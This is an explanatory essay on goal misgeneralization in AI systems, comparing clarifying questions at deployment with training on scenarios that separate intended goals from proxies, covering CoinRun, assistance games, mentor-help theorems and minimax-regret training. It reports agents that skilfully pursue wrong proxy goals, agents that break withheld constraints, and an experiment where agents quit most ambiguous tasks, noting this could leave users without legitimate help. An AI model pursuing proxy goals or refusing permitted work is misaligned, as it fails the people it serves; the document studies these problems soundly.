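# Asking users at deployment or designing training scenarios that reveal intent

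## Ambiguous requests and ambiguous training

An AI system can learn what people want from it beforehand in training, or by asking them while it works. Training examples often fit several goals, so a system may learn one that nobody intended, and the mistake may not show until circumstances change. Designers can guard against this by adding training situations in which the intended goal and the other goals that fit the examples require different actions. They can also let the system ask people what they want. CoinRun, a small video game, illustrates the problem and both remedies.

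### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot rely on one memorized route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. The agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents mostly ran past it and continued to the right-hand end.

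The reward was correct, since agents earned it only for getting the coin. But while the coin is at the wall, "get the coin" and "go right" both earn 10 points, so training on more of these levels can't favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "go right" was easier to learn. They expect agents to learn substitute goals when the substitutes rely on simpler features or can be achieved more often along the way. In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and keys were scarce in the training levels. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

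The *intended goal* is what the people who train or instruct a system want it to pursue, in this case the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training situations, in this case the right-hand end of the level. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal.

Goal misgeneralization differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent remains competent while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a set order by following a partner who knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring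 worse than if it had stood still. The agent could observe the penalties, so it had evidence of the mistake but did not act on it.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues require only that a system behaves as though it were pursuing the wrong goal while being capable of pursuing the right one; it need not represent a goal internally. Working out which goal fits the behaviour can take a separate experiment. To test whether their CoinRun agent had learned to go right or to go to the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, but the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall.

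*Goal misspecification* is a different fault, which lies in the training objective itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes a misspecified objective, which fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even with a perfect objective. The two can also occur together. The difference affects how to fix the problem. More training levels can help the CoinRun agent because the reward in those levels will be right.

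### Moving the coin, or asking about it

The designer can reduce this problem by moving the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test levels. This fixed most of the problem, and randomizing the coin in more levels improved the results further. The incentive behind this change is surprisingly small. An agent that always runs to the right loses at most 10 points in one level out of fifty, or 0.2 points per level on average.

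A level with a misplaced coin is a *discriminating scenario*: a training situation in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the name "distinguishing level" and give an exact condition. Take a level θ, an intended goal R and a proxy goal P. Let Best(R, θ) be the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that earn the highest expected return in that level when R determines the reward, and let Best(P, θ) be the same for P. The level fails to distinguish the goals if

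Best(P, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ),

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training in such a level can never count against perfect pursuit of the proxy. If the inclusion does not hold, at least one policy that is ideal for the proxy loses reward under the intended goal, and training in that level pushes against it.

Variety alone does not guarantee this push. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. At first the cheese was always in the top right corner, and then they let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. When the cheese is only two squares from the corner, an agent heading for the corner still ends up near it.

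The repair also depends on two assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on levels that distinguish the intended goal from others once they have identified them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the intended goal. This is trivial when the goal is to reach a coin, but they concede that in messier tasks the reward may be wrong in exactly these rare cases.

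The other repair leaves the training levels as they are and has the agent ask somebody what to do when it meets a misplaced coin. *Clarification* is a question the system asks a person during a task, together with the answer, and an *ask policy* is the rule or learned habit by which the system decides when and what to ask. With this repair, nobody has to foresee that the coin might move, but the agent has to treat the misplaced coin as a reason to ask. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help whenever it was unsure of its next move, and it asked mostly at the far wall rather than at the coin.

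### When the request is unclear

Most questions language models ask users are about *request ambiguity*, an everyday problem in which a user's instruction leaves open what that user wants in this task. For example, if someone writes "send the report to the team", there may be two drafts of the report, and "the team" may be five people or fifty.

In *AM-Bench*, a set of tests for language-model agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort gaps in requests by whether they affect the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on how the agent may act. Each can be ambiguous or missing. In one version of a task, they replaced a precise request for a line count with a request for a suitable summary. In another version, they named the input file without saying what to produce from it. For a sales report, they replaced the instruction to use one authoritative source with a mention of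 available sources. For a scheduling task, they removed a ban on opening protected material.

Gaps in the constraints are the easiest to overlook because the agent still finishes the work. Agents with unclear or missing constraints completed only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with full instructions, but their compliance with the intended constraints was 73 points lower. That drop doesn't reflect disobedience alone, because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of constraints, including ones they had withheld from the agent, and nobody replied to the agents that asked. Still, breaking the ban on protected files harms a user who cares about it, whether or not the agent knew of the ban, and a question beforehand could have revealed it.

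Huang and colleagues count as clarification only an explicit request to a user or controller for information or permission, so an agent that double-checks its own work or a tool's output does not qualify. Stating an assumption can also be a sensible response to a vague request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write up the results, sorts agents' responses to vague requests into three categories: asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. A stated assumption may be enough for a draft that the user will read and can send back, but it helps much less when the agent has already sent an email to fifty people.

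A good outcome does not prove that the agent noticed the ambiguity. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, includes five cases built on verbs such as "finalize", which can refer to very different operations. None of the models raised the ambiguity with the user. The study uses the term "safety-by-luck" for cases where a model happened to choose the less risky reading. The CoinRun agent was lucky in a similar way throughout training, because every coin was where the agent was already heading.

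### When the training is unclear

*Training ambiguity* means that the training data fit more than one goal, so they do not determine which one the model learns. CoinRun has this ambiguity, and a language model's training data can have it too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fine-tuning set (examples for further training on a particular task) in which a model picks a ship for a trade route, and the most profitable ship is always the one a written charter prescribes. A model that gets every example right may have learned to follow the charter or to maximize profit.

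Suppose the designers wanted the model to follow the charter, and a user later asks for a ship on a route where the charter and profit favor different ships. The user may assume the model will follow the charter and see no need to mention it. If the model still treats both motives as possible, it could notice the conflict and ask which should decide. If it has settled on profit, it has no reason to ask, because profit already determines which ship to choose.

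This is why asking the user helps more with an unclear request than with unclear training. If a request is unclear, the model can ask directly for the missing information, and the user is the natural person to supply it. With unclear training, a question helps only if the model can detect that its own goal is in doubt. Even then, the answer may correct the choice of ship but won't change the learned goal unless somebody also trains the model on that answer.

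Models also learn to ask questions from examples, and those examples can be ambiguous too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. Each expression contained exactly two unknown letters, and in each dialogue the model asked for their values before it answered. When the researchers then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?", even though they had instructed it to give the value once all variables were known. The ten dialogues were equally consistent with "ask for what you need" and "ask something before you answer". This mistake wastes a few seconds of a user's time and is obvious at once, but it would be harder to notice a model answering when it should ask.

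### Whose intent is in doubt

An ambiguous request to send a report leaves unclear what one user wants today, whereas ambiguous training leaves unclear what the designers want from the system across all its users.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes this division of authority explicit. Users set tasks, but their instructions rank below those of "developers", OpenAI's term for customers who build products on its models, not the people who train them. OpenAI's own rules rank above both, including some that no user or developer can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this chain of command as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. If the shipping model asked whether charter or profit should decide, a user could state a preference but might not have the standing to settle the matter, and the reply would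 not reach the model's other conversations.

The same document groups several causes of failure under misaligned goals. One is a misunderstood task, as when the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Another is misalignment, where the assistant pursues the wrong objective because of a fault in the model itself. OpenAI recommends that in all these cases the assistant follow the chain of command, consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is good advice for the desktop request, but it is much less certain to help with a goal learned wrongly in training, because the assistant would have to recognize the fault before it could ask about it. OpenAI calls the document one component of its safety strategy and says that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

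Whether clarification at deployment can replace discriminating scenarios in training depends on four disputed points. Models may fail to notice what is unclear and so not ask. Users may be unable to say what they want, even in reply to a good question. A model that has learned the wrong goal may have no way to discover this and ask about it. Discriminating scenarios, which work well in a game with one coin and one wall, may work less well for language-model agents, whose tasks are far more varied and whose possible proxy goals are much harder to list. As a middle course, designers can question people during training, while the answers can still shape what the system learns.

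## The case for asking users during deployment

However many training examples designers prepare, a deployed system will eventually meet a situation that the examples leave undecided, and someone will then have to tell it what to do. Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument for asking users in 2026. He has also worked on some of the relevant theorems and experiments.

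### Situations that training leaves undecided

Plaut argues that when an AI system does harm after release, the likely cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations it trained on and the ones it meets in use. Developers presumably saw the system behave acceptably in training, or they wouldn't have released it. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults that developers saw and didn't fix.

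Plaut thinks broader training probably helps but can't eliminate the difference between training and deployment. There are too many situations to cover, and the world keeps changing, so an agent may face one that wasn't possible when its designers trained it.

Models sometimes generalize correctly to situations they have never seen, but Plaut argues against relying on this with the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. The robot is then used in a kitchen where a vase is standing on the surface. Breaking the vase could be bad, neutral or even good, and the training data are compatible with all three, so a better learning method wouldn't help.

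Plaut accepts that putting vases in the training data would work for vases, but not for the next thing that nobody thought of. Work by Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher and first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests another reply. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, he described how a robot could learn from the state of a room alone. A broken vase is very hard to put back together, so an intact one suggests that people have taken care not to break it. A robot that knows this can infer, without asking anyone, that it should leave the vase intact. The scene can therefore settle some questions that the training data leave open. It is less likely to show whether this household would rather have the robot move the vase or make the coffee somewhere else.

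The remaining option is supervision. A person could watch the agent constantly and stop it before each mistake, but this becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and people may be too slow to check every action in advance. An AI supervisor would be faster, but it could misgeneralize too. Plaut therefore proposes that the agent request supervision when it is uncertain or notices an unfamiliar situation. Until help arrives, it should take a safe action, such as doing nothing. One person could then supervise many agents. If there are too many agents even for this, Plaut would rather not deploy them in high-stakes work, though he recognizes that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway.

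This argument is strong against the claim that training could cover everything, but defenders of discriminating scenarios don't need that claim. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels was enough to fix most of the problem. Plaut's proposal also depends on training, since he wants designers to train agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

### Wishes that form after training

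Asking can be necessary in familiar situations too, because many wishes don't exist yet when training ends. For example, a user might ask an assistant to book a restaurant for her sister's birthday, having decided only that morning that she wants somewhere quiet. The assistant may have trained on thousands of restaurant bookings, but none of them contains her decision, and even a complete record of her past bookings would offer a clue at best.

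*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* deals with an extreme version of this problem, in which an assistant starts advising someone without knowing their aims or typical errors of judgment. The assistant has to infer both during the task. It tracks how likely each possibility is and plans with the expectation that it will know more later.

Training can still teach an assistant that people differ about noise in restaurants, and so that noise is worth asking about, but it can't teach the assistant what this customer prefers. This part of the case for asking is hard to dispute, but it applies only to request ambiguity.

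### The assistance game

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game for two players, a human and a robot. At each step both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Researchers now call games of this kind *assistance games*.

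The robot's reward depends on a parameter θ that it can't observe, so the robot benefits from learning about θ and the human benefits from helping it. Designers don't have to add a separate incentive to ask or teach. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent treats its reward function as the correct definition of what it should do, even where the designer specified it wrongly.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If the robot's average estimate of θ is m, it values 90 paperclips at 90m, 90 staples at 90(1 − m) and the mixed batch at 50. It should make only paperclips if m is above 5/9, only staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each otherwise.

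Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human very slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that θ is above one half. If it initially considered every value equally likely, its estimate would rise to 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that infers from this that she hardly minds either way will make the mixed batch, worth 50. She gets more by making her preferences clear than by doing her own part of the work as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as an expert would act alone is not always the best way to teach a robot.

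The same thing happens in a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The person sometimes waits instead of adding an ingredient, because the ingredient could mislead the robot about which recipe she has in mind. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone.

### Learning while acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah and several co-authors, compares two designs, and Shah explained the comparison on TalkRL. In *reward learning*, the simpler design, one module first estimates what the human wants, and another then acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single system does both, and asking a question is one of the actions it can plan.

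This lets the system make plans that depend on answers it doesn't have yet. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. So it makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A system that must finish learning before it acts would have to guess the filling or leave all the work until Alice is back.

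The combined system also asks fewer pointless questions. A household robot whose first job is to learn Alice's preferences might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would want to hide if aliens invaded, because both answers would tell it something about what she wants. A robot that is also planning its work can work out that neither answer is likely to affect what it does, and it can postpone the question about aliens until the answer matters.

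Often the robot doesn't need to ask what its user wants. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away, whereas with reward learning it would watch her bake this time and help the next time.

Shah's comparison is about what a system does once trained, not how people train it. Training on human feedback may or may not produce a system that acts like the assistant in the game. The game therefore describes how a good assistant would behave, but doesn't show that any particular kind of training produces one.

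The comparison also assumes ideal agents. An ideal assistant would assign a probability to every reward function Alice might have and update those probabilities as it watched her, which takes too much computation except in small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) noted that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because it is hard to make decisions under this much uncertainty. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) presented what it describes as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly. These results help with the computation, but designers still have to choose a set of possible goals that includes what people want.

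### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up the user's time and delays the work, so an agent trying to serve the user should ask only if the loss it expects to avoid outweighs the lost time and delay.

Suppose the agent has a preferred reading of a request and believes with probability p that this reading is wrong. Acting on a wrong reading does harm h, and a question costs c. Assume for now that the user's answer is always correct and settles the matter. If the agent goes ahead, it expects to lose p × h. If it asks, it loses c. It should ask when

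p × h > c, or equivalently p > c / h.

If acting on a wrong reading does 100 units of harm and asking a question does 5, the agent should ask whenever its doubt is above 5%. It asks at 30% doubt, because going ahead would do 30 units of harm on average, and goes ahead at 1%, where the average harm is 1.

The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If a mistake would delete files that nobody can restore, a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% and an agent with 1% doubt should ask after all. Poor answers raise the threshold. If an answer removes only half the risk, the agent in the original example should ask only when its doubt is above 10%.

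In the office-supplies game, a robot that assigns equal probability to every value of θ makes 50 of each item and has an expected reward of 50. If it could learn θ exactly before choosing, its expected reward would be about 67.8. An exact answer from the user is therefore worth almost 18 points, even though the robot already has a safe option.

All these calculations use the agent's own beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their game always has a best pair of strategies that depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. The human's actual preferences can therefore affect the robot's behaviour only by changing that belief. If the belief is wrong, the robot will also misjudge which questions are worth asking.

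Suppose an agent misreads 30 requests out of 100 but estimates the chance of misreading each one at 1%. It never asks, because by its own estimates asking isn't worthwhile. Its mistakes add up to a loss of 3,000, whereas asking every time would have meant a loss of 500. Too much doubt does less damage. An agent that misreads only one request in 100 but estimates the chance at 30% asks every time, losing 500 to avoid a loss of 100.

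Unjustified certainty can stop an agent from asking even if it follows the rule perfectly. In the extreme case, if a robot initially gives the true θ a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it, and the robot will have no reason to ask about it. An assistance game avoids this only if the robot's initial uncertainty includes what the human actually wants. Designers have to provide that uncertainty before deployment. Current models also often don't ask when they should, as with the "finalize" requests in *AgentAbstain*.

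### What an agent that asks can guarantee

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes make mistakes it can't undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether an agent can avoid such mistakes by asking a mentor, without having to keep asking forever.

Plaut and colleagues model an agent that faces a sequence of T situations. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action carries some risk of catastrophe, which they take to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The agent never sees these risks and learns only from the mentor's answers. *Regret* here is the mentor's chance of getting through all T situations without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks to approach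 zero as T grows.

For this the agent has to be able to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do so when the situations are similar. If x and x′ are two situations and π(x) is what the mentor would do in x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. In other words, the closer x′ is to x, the less extra risk the agent can run by using the mentor's advice for x′ in x.

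Even with this assumption, the answer is no in general. If the share of situations in which the agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so advice about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million situations in 10,000 sections, and the agent may ask 1,000 times. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it has to guess between two actions. When L is 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is less than 1 in 70,000.

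The result changes if the agent knows in advance a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity in two standard ways. The Littlestone dimension limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in one place, their algorithm's regret and the rate at which it asks questions both approach zero.

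The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks a policy according to the weights. If the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action this policy recommends, the algorithm asks the mentor. Otherwise, the agent takes that action.

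Neither kind of question depends on the agent's confidence. An agent following the cost rule would not ask if it were certain but wrong. This agent still asks at random occasionally, and the answers are evidence against the policies that led to its error.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, an agent facing T situations asks for help at random in each one with probability T^(−1/(4n+2)), in addition to any other questions it asks. For a million situations, that probability is 10% when n is 1 and 72% when n is 10. Halving it when n is 10 would take about 4 trillion times as many situations. A different algorithm might do better, but these theorems don't show that an agent in a complicated setting will soon need little help.

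The theorems also depend heavily on the mentor, since the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor does. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all if no such mentor exists. An ordinary user who asks for a report or a restaurant booking may know what she wants but not be this kind of mentor for every action the agent takes. The paper left open whether similar guarantees hold when an action can permanently change the situations the agent faces later. The same three researchers have since studied that problem with Juan Liévano-Karim, in work still under review.

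### Quitting when unsure

For language-model agents, Plaut found it unclear who should play the mentor in an experiment. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), he and others therefore tested a cruder kind of caution, in which the agent stops and explains why. They gave 144 tasks to 12 language models, counting one model twice because they ran it with and without its thinking mode. A language model simulated the tools the tasks involved, such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The requests were harmless in themselves but left out details or safety limits. For example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and an agent that doesn't check first may let in the wrong person.

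Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The basic version didn't mention quitting. Another permitted the agent to quit at any time. The strictest required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Qwen 3 32B, one of the tested models, scored every run for safety and helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

The strict instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 over the basic version and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had the largest safety gain, from 1.01 to 2.22, while its helpfulness fell only from 1.05 to 1.03, even though it quit 72% of the tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed or handled badly anyway. Under the basic instructions, every model except GPT-5 scored below 1.2 out of 3 for helpfulness, which fits that conclusion.

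The average loss in helpfulness was small, but it varied between models. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average across the six proprietary models and by 0.31 for GPT-4o. The open-weight models gained 0.04 on average, but most of them rarely quit, and their safety improved much less. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the strict instructions.

The choice of tasks also favoured quitting. Every request left something out, and the simulator set up conditions in which the agent was likely to go wrong. In ordinary work, where most requests are safe to carry out, an agent that quit this often could be far less useful. Quitting ends the task, and the experiment didn't measure what would happen if a user answered the agent's concern and let it carry on.

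Allowing the agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, much less than telling them when they must quit. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act" in the models. GPT-5, which already had the highest safety score under the basic instructions, quit in only one of the 144 tasks when given permission.

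## The case for training on scenarios that separate the intended goal from its proxies

An agent that is sure of a wrongly learned goal has no reason to ask users about it. If designers can score its behaviour correctly, they can still train it, before anyone uses it, on scenarios where the intended goal and its proxies call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when this succeeds, first by proving theorems and then by running experiments in three small mazes.

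### When a level counts against the proxy

In the simplest maze, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in almost every training level, so the proxy goal of going to that corner usually earns the same reward.

A level is discriminating even if pursuing the proxy costs very little there. To measure the cost, let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ when the intended goal determines the reward, and let V*(θ) be the highest expected return that any policy can get there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has

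V(π, θ) < V*(θ) − C.

If returns range from 0 to 1 and C is 0.8, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly gives up more than 0.8 of the reward in that level.

The words "at least one" matter because training may penalize only some of the policies that are optimal for the proxy. If the mouse can reach the cheese but walls seal off the corner, all policies do equally well on the proxy, whether they fetch the cheese or stand still. Training in this level penalizes standing still but not fetching the cheese. Moving the cheese doesn't always create a discriminating level either. If the mouse can't reach the cheese, every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing about which goal is right.

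Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with β larger than α. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy doesn't hurt performance on the intended goal. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then sees hardly any evidence against the proxy in training, but almost every level it meets in deployment is C-distinguishing.

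### Why a high average is not enough

Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels. In practice it stops a little short of the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy within a tolerance ε of the best average. They prove in their first theorem that when α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C there.

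The proof constructs such a policy, which does what is best for the proxy in every level. In C-distinguishing levels, it does so in a way that loses more than C on the intended goal. In all other levels, what is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the policy loses at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, these levels make up a share β, and the policy loses more than C in each.

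Suppose 1% of training levels are discriminating (α = 0.01), but 90% of deployment levels are (β = 0.9). Suppose also that training gets within 0.02 of the best average (ε = 0.02), and that a policy pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.8 in a discriminating level (C = 0.8). This policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so a developer looking at the average would see nothing wrong. In deployment it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average.

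The theorem shows that training can end with this policy, but not how likely that is. Other policies within the tolerance pursue the intended goal, and the agent might learn one of those instead.

Even when α exceeds ε, a policy within ε of the best training average can still lose up to ε / α on average in the discriminating levels. If ε is 0.02, the average loss in those levels can reach 0.67 when they make up 3% of training levels, and 0.2 when they make up 10%. Designers don't know ε in advance, so they can't calculate a safe share. A 2% share fixed most of the problem in CoinRun, but the same share could fail in another game.

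### Training for the worst case

The alternative is to judge a policy by the levels where it does worst. *Regret* here is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. In training for *minimax expected regret*, an adversary, which is a program that selects levels, picks the mix of levels on which the agent's average regret is highest. The agent tries to make even that regret as low as possible:

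min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ),

where Λ is a mix of levels and G is the policy's average regret on that mix.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever α and β are. In the example, the worst possible loss falls from more than 0.72 to 0.02.

The proof relies on the theorem's assumption that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can therefore act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could pick. The deployment levels are one such mix, so the same bound applies to them.

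The proof is short because the training objective already requires nearly everything the theorem guarantees. A policy that does well on every possible mix of levels will do well on the mix it meets in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every mix must be within ε of minimax regret. The remaining problem is the practical one of finding the worst levels and learning from them. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only gradually. If its mix falls short of the highest possible regret by up to δ, the policy may lose up to ε + δ in deployment.

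An adversary that picks the levels where the agent earns the least reward will favor levels that nobody could solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, typically around 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents did badly everywhere, probably because they so rarely earned any reward to learn from. An adversary that seeks high regret avoids unsolvable levels, because even the best policy scores zero on them, which makes their regret zero.

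The second theorem becomes weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm has the goal. It earns 1 for choosing the right arm and loses 1 for choosing the wrong one. If it guesses, it earns 0 on average, whereas an agent that knew the arm would earn 1, so its regret is 1 and practice can't reduce it.

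Suppose the agent must also learn to solve ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in those mazes never exceeds 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, even though the agent has nothing more to learn from them. An agent that can't solve a single ordinary maze still meets the minimax standard. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in every situation that can occur in the T-mazes, then letting the adversary start again on the remaining levels. They report that an algorithm built on this idea kept learning where training against the usual adversary stalled.

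The T-maze also shows a limit of designed scenarios. Someone who knows which arm is correct could remove the agent's regret by answering one question. A user could do the same when the agent has no way to observe what they want.

### Finding the levels without knowing the proxy

The adversary needs only an estimate of the agent's regret in each level, which is how much better the agent could have done. It doesn't need to be told that the mouse is heading for the corner, and the designers don't need to know. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere within reach, so the levels with the cheese elsewhere rank highest by regret.

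*Domain randomization*, the standard method, generates each new batch of levels from a fixed mix and trains the agent on all of them. If 1% of the levels are discriminating, the agent spends about 1% of its training on them throughout.

*Prioritized level replay* keeps a store of levels (4,096 in these experiments). In some rounds it generates new levels, measures how the agent does in them and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. Suppose it has generated 10,000 levels, of which 100 are discriminating. All 100 should be near the top of the store, so the agent trains on them repeatedly. As it learns to fetch the misplaced cheese, its regret on those levels falls and other levels replace them.

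Replay can only repeat levels that have already come up. A more elaborate method, ACCEL, also makes variants of levels it has just trained on. In the mazes, it made 12 small random edits at a time, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and kept the variants with high regret. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could turn one rare discriminating level into many but couldn't create the first one.

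Both methods have to estimate the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators. The practical one uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a given level. The exact one solves each maze with an algorithm, which works for a small grid but is seldom possible in harder tasks. They included it to see what an estimator better than today's might achieve.

### Results in three mazes

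Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of discriminating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with separate runs at 0% and 100%. They tested every agent on newly generated discriminating levels.

| Maze | Usual training level | Discriminating level | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
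| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, agents trained by domain randomization did poorly on the discriminating levels. They still did well on ordinary levels, so they had kept their skills. On the discriminating levels they went to the corner, took the dish or collected more keys than they could use, as goal misgeneralization would predict.

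The regret-based methods mostly needed far fewer discriminating levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that pursued the cheese when 1% of levels were discriminating, and some did at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with the exact estimator, produced agents that learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. The weakest combination was replay with the practical estimator.

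These methods take about twice as long to run, because the adversary has to try out levels without training the agent on them. A training run in Cheese in the Corner took 80 minutes instead of 40. Spending the extra time on domain randomization doesn't reliably close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents this way for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. With a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With lower shares, they still did worse than most agents trained on regret for 200 million steps.

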